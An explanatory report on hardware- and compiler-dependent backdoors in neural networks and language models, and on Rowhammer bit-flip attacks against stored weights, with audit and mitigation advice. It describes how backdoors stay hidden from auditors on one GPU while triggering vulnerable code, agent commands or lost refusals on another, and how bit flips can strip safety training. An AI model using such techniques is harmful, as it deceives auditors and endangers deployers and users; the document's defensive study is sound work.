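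The two GPUs gave different results because they ran different kernels. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and software libraries choose kernels to suit the device. Each kernel splits a long sum into groups and combines them in its own order. The order can also depend on batching, when a server processes several requests together to save time. A user's answer may therefore vary slightly with how busy the service is.

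A model can produce different results on the same type of chip, depending on how the chip is configured. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides an A100 into smaller virtual GPUs. In tests by Möller and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet-18 produced identical results on an ordinary A100 and on one running this feature, but two other classifiers produced different results.

The number format affects the size of these differences. Neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart in BF16 and about 0.000002 apart in FP32. If a language model's scores for two possible next words fall in this range, BF16 arithmetic can easily turn a small difference into a tie or reverse the order.

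A compiler rewrites a model's calculations to make them faster, often by merging several operations into one. Chen and colleagues describe a tiny network that calculated

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}},$$

which the compiler simplified to $0.1x + 0.2$. In exact arithmetic the two are equal. On a computer, they can round differently because the original adds 0.3 and then subtracts 0.1, while the compiled version adds 0.2 in one step.

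Platforms also differ in how they handle very small numbers. The smallest positive number that BF16 can store at full precision is $2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. Smaller values, down to $2^{-133}$, are called subnormals, and some platforms replace them with zero. *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK's account of its own research, describes a simple test that doubled 4,096 numbers, each equal to $2^{-130}$ or $-2^{-130}$. A Mac with an M5 Max chip returned zero every time, while an A100 gave the correct answer every time.

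These differences build up as data passes through a network. Loose and colleagues ran the language model Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including GPUs, Google's TPU chips, server processors and Apple computers. Most platforms could already be told apart at the first layer, and the gaps grew with every later layer. Only two pairs of platforms gave the same values throughout, one pair of Intel Xeon processors and one pair of AMD EPYC processors. None of these four chips supports BF16 directly, so their software simulates it with 32-bit arithmetic.

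### When a small difference changes an answer

A classifier chooses the category with the highest score. Suppose the gap between its top two scores is $g$, and moving to another platform changes each score by at most $\epsilon$. The top score could fall by $\epsilon$ while the second rises by $\epsilon$, so the second can catch up only if

$$g \le 2\epsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues measured $\epsilon$ for three image classifiers, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The largest changes ranged from $10^{-12}$ to about $10^{-6}$. A change of $10^{-6}$ can alter a decision only if the top two scores are within $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of each other. All 100 test images kept the same label in every setting.

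A result like this is reassuring only about the images tested. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for comparing a compiled model $C$ with its original $M$. The strictest requires $C(x) = M(x)$ for every input $x$, and none of the compilers met it. A weaker standard requires only that both models choose the same category for every input, but nobody can check them all. In practice, a tester can establish only that the two models chose the same category on the inputs tried.

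Compilation can change a model's predictions on some inputs even if nobody has attacked the model. Chen and colleagues searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found natural triggers, which are input features that cause such a change, in 31 of them. They found these triggers by deliberately searching for near ties in the models' outputs, so the result gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter one.

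Each token a language model generates affects the ones that follow. If two tokens are almost equally likely early in an answer, small numerical differences between platforms can change which one is chosen and lead to quite different texts. Such differences in wording are normal and do not suggest a backdoor. A tester should look for a harmful behaviour that is much more common on one platform than on another.

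### Attacks on image classifiers

Möller and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a chosen photograph differently on two GPUs. They used three networks and five NVIDIA GPU configurations from three hardware generations. For each pair of configurations, they repeated the attack on 100 randomly chosen photographs. The average success rate was at least 94% for every network and GPU, excluding the pair that gave identical results for ResNet-18. The manipulated models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy.

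In a harder version, the label had to be wrong on one GPU and right on all the others. Between 64% and 99% of attempts succeeded, depending on the network and the target. In those cases, testing the photograph only on the other GPUs would have missed the wrong label.

The attack works on only a few inputs at a time. Its success rate stayed above 50% with up to four photographs in one model, but it became ineffective with larger sets. An attacker could still use it against a system where one decision matters, such as whether to recognise a particular face. A general test would almost certainly miss it, because the tester would have to pick the same photograph as the attacker.

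The compiler backdoor of Chen and colleagues works on any image that contains the attacker's trigger. They tested it on six models, three compilers and two hardware platforms. The trigger succeeded no more often than random guessing before compilation, and 100% of the time afterwards. On ordinary images, every model made the same predictions before and after compilation, so comparing those predictions would not reveal the backdoor. Four backdoor detectors also found nothing in the uncompiled models.

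An attacker does not need to know exactly how the victim will compile the model. Chen and colleagues report that the attack also worked across different combinations of compiler and hardware. Switching from one popular compiler to another is therefore not a dependable defence.

### Attacks on language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended compiler backdoors to language models with one to three billion parameters. The four tasks, each with two possible answers, were judging the sentiment of film reviews, checking medical treatments, deciding whether a physical action was safe, and choosing a software tool. When the models were compiled with PyTorch's Inductor, a trigger produced the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases, averaged over the four models and four tasks. The same models answered correctly about 93% of the time when run uncompiled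 with the trigger present.

The results for CUDAGraphs, another way of speeding up PyTorch models, are much less convincing. The text gives an average success rate of about 74%, but the figures in the table average 61%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The uncompiled models in that table also answered only 58% of the triggered questions correctly, so a tester who had the trigger would have noticed a problem without compiling them.

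The trigger is also less practical than a secret phrase. It consists of numbers inserted in place of the model's usual representation of words, so an outsider who can only type text probably could not supply it. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no trigger, but it works on inputs chosen in advance and generalises poorly to others.

Their evidence about safety training is thin. In the one example they print, the compiled model agrees to a hacking request, while the uncompiled model apologises as if refusing but then offers the same hacking strategy. The example shows little more than that compilation can change the first words of an answer.

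In FloatDoor, Loose and colleagues trained a model to respond to numerical differences between platforms, first by adding a different invisible character to its answers on each platform. Between 92% and 99% of answers had the right character, depending on the platforms compared. The lowest figure was for the H100 and H200, two closely related NVIDIA GPUs. Testers should compare the raw tokens as well as the displayed text, because the character would not be visible on the screen.

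In a more harmful version, Qwen3-8B wrote vulnerable code on one platform, the target A100, while the auditor used an H200. Loose and colleagues tested the model on difficult Python tasks and used a static analyser to find vulnerabilities.

| Model and platform | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Before training on the harmful task | 11.8% |
| Manipulated model, auditor's H200 | 15.7% |
| Manipulated model, target A100 | 49.0% |

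An auditor with only the H200 would see a model slightly worse than its earlier version. The auditor would need about 1,200 independent tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 15.7% from 11.8%. An auditor who also tested on the other GPU would need only about 30 tasks on each GPU to distinguish 49.0% from 15.7%.

General benchmarks would not have revealed the manipulation, because the manipulated model scored only about one point lower on MMLU and 1.6 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The main result is somewhat uncertain, since the rate on the A100 had a standard deviation of nine percentage points over three runs, but that variation is too small to explain the gap between the GPUs.

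CertiK researchers connected a model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". Codex opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but replied with a polite greeting when the model ran on a remote A100. The weight files had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check the device's name.

*New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack exploits very small values inside the model, which become zero on the Mac but not on the A100. Opening Calculator is harmless, but an agent with permission to run commands could do damage.

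The demonstration also tested refusals. Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports that the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused all 20 selected requests on both machines. The manipulated version still refused on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal phrase. On 18 further requests, the program found signs of refusal in 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100.

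The refusal counts differ clearly between the machines, but they do not measure how much harmful help the model gave, because the program looked only for typical refusal phrases and did not check whether an answer carried out the request. CertiK sells security services and both built and tested these models, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, the simple multiplication test is easy for others to repeat, and the main claim is consistent with what Loose and colleagues found.

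In one CertiK experiment, the harmful version of the agent appeared on the Mac, and in the other, the refusals disappeared on the A100. A deployer therefore can't treat either type of hardware as the safe one.

### Running the audit

Four comparisons cover the main possibilities:

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the production stack | Harmful behaviour that users would meet there | A chosen input or trigger that is absent from the tests |
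| The same tests on a second stack | Whether the behaviour depends on the platform | Behaviour that both stacks share |
| Compiled and uncompiled runs on one machine | Whether compilation changes the behaviour | Effects of the hardware itself, and triggers that are absent from the tests |
| Repeat tests after an update | Behaviour that the new stack activates | The same inputs and triggers as before |

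The production test matters most. It should use the same GPU model, drivers, libraries, number formats and compiler settings as the live service. If the service runs on part of a shared GPU, the test should too. Batch sizes should also be realistic. Möller and colleagues attacked models that handled one image at a time, and Loose and colleagues also fixed the batch size at one, so neither main result shows what would happen on a busy server.

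If a service runs on a mixture of GPUs, the deployer should test each type separately, because an average over the whole fleet could hide a problem on one of them. For example, if a tenth of requests went to A100s and the rest to H200s, the manipulated FloatDoor model would write vulnerable code in about 19% of answers overall, even though the rate on the A100s is 49%. The deployer should also record which machine handled each request, so that an engineer can rerun a suspicious one on the same machine.

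The second stack should differ enough from the first to give different numerical results. Before running the full test, the auditor can compare the two stacks' raw next-token scores on a few prompts. If every bit matches, the second stack probably adds no information. A machine from another manufacturer is a sensible choice, since both the hardware and the software libraries will differ.

The auditor should give both stacks the same prompts, with random sampling turned off in at least one run. The auditor can then score the behaviours listed earlier, such as vulnerable code and harmful compliance, and apply the same paired statistics. A trusted model from the same family makes a good control. If the trusted model also writes more vulnerable code on the A100, the cause could be an ordinary numerical effect. If only the suspect model does so, the auditor has good reason to reject it.

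Differences in a model's internal values between platforms might also be a warning sign. Loose and colleagues found that their training greatly increased these differences in the middle of the network. An auditor could compare them in the suspect model and a trusted one. Nobody appears to have tested this as a detector, so there is no threshold or false-alarm rate, and harmless fine-tuning might also increase the differences.

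Comparing compiled and uncompiled runs is the cheapest of the four checks because it needs only one machine. Wang and colleagues recommend using the tested configuration as a reference and looking for large departures from it after optimisation. This can expose a model whose ordinary behaviour changes once it is compiled, but it would not expose the backdoors described by Chen and colleagues unless the inputs contained the trigger.

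Searching for a trigger that works only after compilation is difficult. Many scanners need gradients, and compiled models usually lack the functions that calculate them. A scanner can use the uncompiled model instead, but the trigger has no effect there. For a sensitive service, it may be better to skip compilation and accept slower responses. This would keep a compiler-triggered backdoor inactive, but not one activated by hardware. Some phones and small devices can run a model only after compilation, so skipping it is not always possible.

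Antipov reports that CertiK recommends repeating the audit after any change of hardware, driver or inference engine. A compiler update should also prompt a new audit. These changes can happen without the deployer's involvement, for example when a cloud provider moves a service to newer GPUs. Deployers can avoid unplanned changes by fixing the versions in the deployment record and allowing updates only after a test. The full set of tests may be too slow for every minor update, but a short comparison of raw scores will show whether the arithmetic has changed. If it has, the deployer should run the remaining tests.

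CertiK also advises limiting what an agent may do. This is useful because auditors cannot test every input. An unexpected command from the model to open a program can do little harm if the agent needs a person's approval or has no permission to run commands.

### How well the mitigations work

In experiments, several simple changes disabled platform-triggered backdoors, apparently because the attacks depend on fine numerical details. The table combines two sets of tests. Möller and colleagues measured how often their image backdoors still worked. Loose and colleagues measured how often a FloatDoor model still produced the right invisible character on both an H100 and an H200.

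| Change | Image backdoors still working | FloatDoor still working | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit computation | At least 94% when built for 32-bit models | 0% | Slower, with up to twice the memory of 16-bit weights |
| Removing 10% of the weights | Not tested | 0% | Benchmark scores changed by less than half a point |
| Noise in the weights, $\sigma = 0.0003$ | Not tested | 65% | 0.2 points on MMLU |
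| Noise in the weights, $\sigma = 0.001$ | Not tested | 11% | 0.4 points on MMLU |
| Noise in the weights, $\sigma = 0.003$ | Not tested | 1% | 4.4 points on MMLU |
| One step of clean fine-tuning | 0% to 6% | Not tested | A short training run and a new round of tests |
| Varied batch sizes | From almost none to almost all | Not tested | Less repeatable results |
| Mixed precision | About 10% to 25% | Not tested | Some operations become less precise |

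The two groups got different results for 32-bit computation because they tested different things. The FloatDoor model had learned to respond to differences in BF16 arithmetic, and switching to 32 bits removed the pattern it relied on. Möller and colleagues built their backdoors in 32-bit models from the start, and 32-bit arithmetic makes the differences between GPUs smaller but does not eliminate them. Switching a 16-bit model to 32 bits may therefore disable a backdoor, but a model that already runs in 32 bits could still have one that works.

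Loose and colleagues used 32-bit computation to approximate LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Their version stored everything in 32 bits, so the weights of a four-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB instead of the 8 GB needed in BF16. LayerCast should avoid most of that extra memory, but it still slows the model down. Loose and colleagues call the overhead significant but don't measure it.

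Light pruning did equally well and barely reduced the model's performance. Loose and colleagues removed the smallest 10% of the weights in each row of a weight matrix. A second method, Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and how strongly their inputs are activated, worked just as well. Pruning more heavily has no benefit. Removing the smallest 30% lowered the MMLU score by 4.1 points, and removing half ruined the model.

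Adding noise had an unpredictable effect on FloatDoor. At $\sigma = 0.00001$, the backdoor still worked 39% of the time, averaged over three random trials. The standard deviation was 46 percentage points, so the noise evidently disabled the backdoor in some trials and not in others. Increasing $\sigma$ to 0.0003 raised the average to 65%. Noise of 0.001 was more effective and did little harm to the model, but the backdoor still worked 11% of the time, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The same amount of noise worked well against several quantization attacks, but these results suggest that it would be less dependable against FloatDoor.

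All the FloatDoor figures come from the model that produced invisible characters, not the one that wrote vulnerable code, and they count a success only if each platform produced its own character. A score of 0% therefore means that the model no longer distinguished the two platforms correctly, but it does not show that the harmful behaviour would disappear. After the same treatment, a vulnerable-code model might write secure code everywhere or vulnerable code everywhere. An ordinary test would reveal the second outcome, so the deployer should repeat the safety tests after applying any of these changes.

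Brief fine-tuning was the best defence for image classifiers. Möller and colleagues trained the manipulated models on a random batch of 256 ordinary images. After one training step, the backdoor still worked in 6.0% of cases for a vision transformer, 0.3% for ResNet-18 and none for EfficientNetV2-S. After three steps, every figure was below 1%. The researchers recommend changing the model in this way rather than relying on normal variation in deployment to disable the backdoor.

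It is unclear how well this carries over to language models. Wang and colleagues say that light fine-tuning is an effective defence against their compiler backdoors, but give no figures. They also propose input noise, different batch sizes and different number formats, but report no results. Loose and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Some quantization attacks survive fine-tuning. A FloatDoor model responds to its platform on every prompt, and that behaviour may be harder to remove than one wrong label.

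Varying the batch size gave the least consistent results. Depending on the network, the GPUs and the batch size, the image backdoors worked almost always, about half the time, about a fifth of the time or almost never, and a deployer would not know which applied. Mixed precision, which runs some of a 32-bit model's operations in 16 bits, worked better, but the backdoor still succeeded in about 25% of cases for the vision transformer, 20% for EfficientNetV2-S and 10% for ResNet-18.

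Adding noise to input images is another possible defence. Möller and colleagues measured this noise in units in the last place, the gaps between neighbouring floating-point values. The backdoors survived noise of up to about 1,000 units and quickly weakened above that. For a 32-bit number near 1, 1,000 units is about 0.0001, much smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. Noise too faint to see may therefore be enough, although the deployer would need to check that it did not reduce accuracy.

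Loose and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for these mitigations, and acknowledge that such an attacker might overcome them. The figures in the table therefore show how the defences perform against an attacker who did not expect them. A deployer with an unfamiliar 16-bit language model could reasonably prune 10% of its weights, since this has so little downside, but should still run the production test.

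### What repeatable computation fixes

Deterministic computation fixes the order of operations so that a model gives exactly the same result whenever it receives the same input on the same stack. Batch-invariant computation also ensures that a request gets the same result whichever other requests share its batch. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4 as a model whose developers enforce this consistency.

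With random sampling turned off, any difference between two runs must come from something the tester changed, such as a driver or a compiler setting. Batch-invariant computation prevents a model from behaving well in a quiet test but differently on a busy server. If a user reports a harmful answer, an engineer can reproduce it without recreating the server's traffic at that moment.

Two kinds of machine can each give consistent results and still disagree with each other. For example, an A100 could return 0.99999994 every time it calculates a given sum of squares, while an H100 could always return 0.99999905. In CertiK's multiplication test, one machine returned zero for all 4,096 numbers and the other for none of them. To match, two platforms must add numbers in the same order, round at the same points, treat subnormals alike and use the same approximations for functions such as exponentials.

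Repeatable computation could make a platform-triggered backdoor more reliable, because the numerical pattern that triggers it would no longer vary with the batch. It would also make the backdoor easier to find on the production stack and to demonstrate to someone else.

Fixing only the operations with the largest differences is unlikely to be enough. In the vision transformer, Möller and colleagues traced most of the difference between some GPUs to the first layer. The attack worked just as well between the H100 and the A100, even though that layer gave identical results on both and the rest of the model differed only slightly.

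Some machines give exactly the same results. Loose and colleagues could not distinguish four Apple chips, from the M1 to the M4, when the model ran on their CPUs. The chips' built-in GPUs, which people usually use to run language models on a Mac because they are faster, gave different results. An auditor who wants to substitute one machine for another should compare their raw outputs on several hundred varied prompts, using the model that will be deployed. Machines that match on one model may differ on another, as the results for ResNet-18 and the vision transformer on the two A100 configurations showed.

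## Protecting stored weights from bit flips

The quantization and platform attacks described so far rely on weights someone prepared before deployment. A bit-flip attack can start from a sound model that has passed all its tests, because the attacker changes a few bits of the weights later, in the server's memory. The service uses the altered weights until it reloads them, and only defences that work while it runs can help.

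### Why a bit's position matters

If a 32-bit floating-point weight has sign bit $s$, exponent $e$ and fraction $f$, its value is normally

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right).$$

Flipping the sign bit reverses the weight's sign, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight of 1.5 by only about 0.0000001. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent by 128, which multiplies or divides the weight by about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Most weights are between -1 and 1, where the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping it makes them enormous.

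Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, state that flipping the highest exponent bit of 1.5 gives about $3.1 \times 10^{38}$, but that is the result for 0.9. Flipping that bit in 1.5 sets all eight exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an invalid result. The table shows both cases, a 16-bit example from *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), and an 8-bit integer.

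| Format and original weight | Sign bit flipped | Next-highest bit flipped | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, 1.5 | −1.5 | NaN | 1.5000001 |
| FP32, 0.9 | −0.9 | $3.1 \times 10^{38}$ | Changes by 0.00000006 |
| FP16, 0.5 | −0.5 | 32,768 | 0.500488 |
| 8-bit integer, 0.40 | −0.88 | 1.04 | 0.41 |

The integer in the last row is 40, and each step is worth 0.01. Integers have no exponent, so even the worst flip moves the weight by only 128 steps. The result is wrong but still roughly the same size as other weights in the block.

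But quantized models still contain some floating-point numbers. In the GGUF format Q4_0, 32 weights share one 16-bit scale. If that scale is 0.01, flipping its highest exponent bit changes it to 655, and every non-zero weight in the block grows by the same factor. Small parts of a network, such as the values that keep activations within a normal range, often stay in floating point too.

### What bit flips have done to models

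Rakin and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on stored weights in 2019, using simulated flips. DeepHammer followed in 2020 with real flips in a computer's main memory. Between three and a few tens of chosen flips could ruin a network's accuracy, according to Guo and colleagues' summary of this early work. *Terminal Brain Damage*, another simulation from 2019, found that a single flip in the highest exponent bit could be enough, and that almost half of the weights were susceptible.

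Lin and colleagues confirmed this on a real graphics card with GPUHammer. They attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on an NVIDIA A6000 with its error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, and the other four networks did no better. Flipping a fraction bit lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

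They tried each flip on 50 different, randomly chosen weights per network, one at a time, and reported the worst result. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, and eight were enough to destroy nearly all of the accuracy on average. An attacker who only wants to break a 16-bit model therefore does not need to know which weights matter. The attack failed on 32-bit models because none of the flips they had found would land on the highest exponent bit.

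A single bit flip can disable a language model, even though language models have many more weights. When Guo and colleagues simulated flips in bits other than the sign bit, one flip was enough to reduce each of their seven BF16 models to zero on both MMLU and a sentiment test. A score of zero is worse than guessing, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. Guo and colleagues say an earlier study found language models fairly tolerant of bit flips, but that study flipped only sign bits.

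Their 8-bit results fit the pattern in the table of flips. With only the integers exposed, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others took three to seven. When they also allowed flips in the values the quantizer left in floating point, one flip was enough in all 14. The altered weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a scan for abnormally large weights would have found nothing.

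Other attacks leave the model working, which makes them harder to notice:

- *PrisonBreak* (2024) undid the safety training of language models with at most 25 flips, and produced such flips in the real memory of an A6000.
- OneFlip (2025) planted a backdoor in full-precision networks with a single flip, according to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, who list it among the attacks on real memory.
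- Lin, Zheng and colleagues made language models keep writing long after they should have stopped. Outputs became up to 87 times longer while their meaning stayed largely intact, so a customer who pays by the word would get a much larger bill.

The models in the Groundhog study use a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network (the experts). The flips were in the router. The study's most striking average, an increase of 5,912%, came from switching experts off directly, not from flipping bits. The experiments ran on A100 GPUs, on which GPUHammer had produced no flips, and the study appears to have simulated them.

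An attacker can also target data that the model stores as it runs. Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. The serving program vLLM processes that text once, caches the intermediate results and reuses them for every request that starts the same way. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated single bit flips in this shared cache. In 13 of the 16 bit positions of a BF16 number, a flip changed between 20% and 50% of the answers, depending on the position, but almost never produced obvious nonsense. In one example, a suggested label for a picture of an atom changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen".

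Many of these changes were probably harmless rewording. As the previous section explained, tiny numerical differences can change the rest of an answer, and most of the altered answers stayed close to the originals in meaning. The cache is still a worrying target because the damage did not fade over 100 further requests. Requests that began with different text were unaffected, which would make the fault hard to trace.

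| Work | Effect | Number of flips | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | Accuracy close to guessing | Three to tens | Simulated |
| DeepHammer, 2020 | Accuracy close to guessing | Three to tens | Real, main memory |
| Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer, 2025 | Image classifiers at about 0.1% accuracy | 1 | Real, GPU memory |
| OneFlip, 2025 | Backdoor in a full-precision network | 1 | Real |
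| *PrisonBreak* | Language models lose their safety training | Up to 25 | Real, GPU memory |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Language models score near zero | Usually 1 | Simulated |
| Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Outputs up to 87 times longer | A small number | Apparently simulated |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026 | Changed answers from cached state | 1 | Simulated |

The simulated results are upper limits on the damage, because the simulated attacker can flip any bit. In real memory, only certain cells are weak enough to flip, and each tends to flip in one direction.

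### What an attacker needs

A Rowhammer attacker has to run code on the same processor as the model, typically as another customer of the same cloud service. Sending prompts to the model is not enough for any of these attacks.

A company that runs its model on its own GPU, with no other users, has removed the most obvious route for a Rowhammer attack, but it may still run code that it did not write. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points to software packages pulled in by a script and to AI agents working in a sandbox.

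The memory also has to be susceptible. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues found eight flips after testing four banks (sections of memory) of an A6000 for 30 hours each, and none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Toronto group, reported an average of 14,311 flips per bank on an A6000 with ECC off, and thousands per bank on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The scarcity of flips in the earlier tests is therefore no longer a good reason to regard the threat as remote. The group found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the stacked memory used in most data-centre GPUs, or with GDDR6X, nor on newer cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000.

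Precise attacks require knowledge of the model. Guo and colleagues and Lin, Zheng and colleagues both assume the attacker has the weights, which is realistic for models that anyone can download. Keeping a fine-tuned version private gives some protection, but perhaps not much, because fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. An attacker must also get the right weight into a vulnerable place in memory, which takes time and does not always work.

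These conditions rule out the attacks published so far against most deployments on dedicated data-centre hardware, but they are much less reassuring for someone who rents part of a workstation card. When GPUHammer came out in 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was actively exploiting it. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, so a deployer should now assume that attackers no longer need to develop the technique themselves.

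### ECC and its limits

ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware notice and repair errors. From the behaviour of the A6000, Lin and colleagues inferred that it keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to hold eight 16-bit weights. What happens next depends on how many of the protected bits have flipped:

- If one bit has flipped, the hardware corrects it and the program continues.
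- If two have flipped, the hardware detects the error but cannot correct it. On these cards, every program on the GPU stops and the card needs a reset.
- If three have flipped, the pattern can look like a single error somewhere else. In the case that Lin and colleagues observed, the hardware "corrected" a healthy bit, which left four wrong bits, and recorded a successful repair.

GPUHammer (Lin and colleagues) reports that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and used about 6.5% of the memory. ECC is off by default on cards such as the A6000. Some newer memory also has error correction inside the chip, and TechSpot says that Blackwell and Hopper cards with this feature use it automatically. On-chip correction can hide single flips, but several flips together can still defeat it.

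In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA pointed out that the GPUHammer researchers had shown that ECC mitigates the problem (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

GPUThor caused memory errors on an A6000 even with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues attacked four banks for about a day each, causing 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. The Hacker News gives a lower rate, one error every two hours, based on a single bank. Lin and colleagues took 18 minutes as a typical recovery time for a cloud server. With recoveries that long, hourly crashes would keep the machine out of service for almost a quarter of the time.

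The researchers also used these errors to gain full control of the host computer from an ordinary user program. Preparation took about four days, and the final step less than two minutes. They could enable ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not offer the setting. Some outlets, including The Next Web, wrongly reported that the attack worked with ECC on all four cards. Deployers who rent a GPU should ask whether ECC is on, since they may not be able to turn it on later.

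GPUThor did not alter a model's weights on a card with ECC, and doing so directly would be difficult. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 57,000 flips in four banks, but only 53 places had two flips within the same 16 bytes. ECC would have repaired nearly all the rest. A silent change to a weight needs at least three flips together, which the researchers saw once in four days of attacks.

The more serious risk is that an attacker who controls the host can overwrite the weights. ECC will not detect the change, because the hardware calculates new check bits whenever a program writes to memory.

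NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. As OSG relays it, the company now recommends several measures together:

- Enable ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Enable the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the host's main memory that a GPU can reach, and check that it is working.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Watch for corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows of memory.
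- Review who shares each GPU and how the system separates their work.

The notice warns against treating ECC as a complete solution and says a driver update cannot fully fix the problem. The Next Web reports that the researchers think a full fix needs new hardware.

The IOMMU is worth enabling to protect the host, but it does not protect the weights in the GPU's own memory. Its protection of the host is also incomplete. In the GPUThor experiments, the attack that relied on the silent error worked with the IOMMU on, while the one that relied on detected errors worked only with it off.

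Monitoring memory errors takes little effort, and a sudden rise in corrected errors is a good reason to suspect an attack. A GPU also retires a row of memory after an uncorrectable error. It has eight spare rows per bank, and the A6000 under attack ran out of them within 18 hours. However, Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the GPU does not retire a row after a silent corruption. The deployer should set an alarm on the rate of new errors rather than on a large total.

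### Separating tenants and refreshing memory

GPUThor advises against sharing a physical GPU between customers who do not trust one another. For most deployers, this is the most effective measure available, because it removes the other customers who could carry out the attack, whatever type of memory the card has. It costs more, since the deployer must pay for the whole card.

If customers must share a GPU, the risk depends on how they share it. GPUHammer exploited time-slicing, in which customers take turns on the GPU while their data stays in the same memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature instead gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and its Confidential Computing feature assigns whole GPUs to one customer's virtual machine. Lin and colleagues say that both features prevent their attack on another customer's model, because the attacker's data and the victim's must share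 a memory bank for it to work. They inferred this from how the features work and did not test it.

A deployer who switches to a partitioned GPU should repeat the platform tests from the previous section, since partitioning can change a model's numerical results.

Better-timed memory refreshes would address the fault itself. Memory cells slowly lose their charge, so the hardware rewrites every row many times a second. Rowhammer accesses one row repeatedly, which makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 accesses to one row within a 23-millisecond refresh period to flip a bit. Refreshing the neighbouring rows before a row reaches that count prevents the flips.

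Existing GDDR6 chips try to do this by tracking the busiest rows, but they can track only a limited number, and GPUHammer and GPUThor both bypassed this protection. Two newer schemes are stricter. Refresh Management gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is busy, and Per-Row Activation Counting keeps a count for every row. Some GDDR6X chips already use Refresh Management, which may be one reason GPUThor caused no flips there. Manufacturers have to build these features into the hardware, so a deployer can get them only by choosing a different card.

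### Checksums over blocks of weights

ECC checks a few bytes at a time and knows nothing about the model. A deployer can add a check of the weights themselves, which will notice a change whether it came from Rowhammer, a failing chip or a program that overwrote them. It works as follows:

1. Load the model from a file whose hash matches the deployment record.
2. Divide the weights in GPU memory into blocks of, say, a few megabytes. Calculate a hash of each block and store the results on another machine.
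3. While the service runs, read one block back from GPU memory and calculate its hash again.
4. Compare the new hash with the stored one. If they match, move on to the next block, and start again from the beginning after the last one.
5. If they differ, stop sending requests to that GPU and replace the block from the verified file.

The hashes have to be computed from the weights in memory, because the serving program may quantize or rearrange the weights while loading them, and they would then no longer match the file byte for byte. The deployer can load the model on two machines of the same type and check that the block hashes agree before trusting them. Storing the hashes off the host keeps an attacker who takes it over from changing the weights and the hashes together. Such an attacker could still tamper with the checking program, so this defence is much stronger against bit flips than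 against a complete takeover.

A simple sum is less reliable than a hash for detecting bit flips, because changes can cancel out. Suppose a block holds the integers 40, −12, 7 and 90, which add up to 125. If one flip turns 40 into 104, the sum rises to 189 and the change is detectable. If a second flip then turns 90 into 26, the sum returns to 125 and the check misses both changes. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would change in both cases. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that faster hashes such as xxHash3 would also work, since random-looking flips are easier to detect than a forged file.

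The main choice is how often to check. If each block is due for a check every $T$ seconds and the service handles $r$ requests a second, a flip can affect up to

$$rT$$

requests before the check finds it, and $rT/2$ on average. Checking a model of size $M$ means reading $M/T$ bytes a second. The table assumes a 16 GB model, 50 requests a second and a GPU that can read 800 GB a second.

| Time to check every block | Share of memory bandwidth | Requests at risk on average | Requests at risk at worst |
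|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2% | 25 | 50 |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 250 | 500 |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
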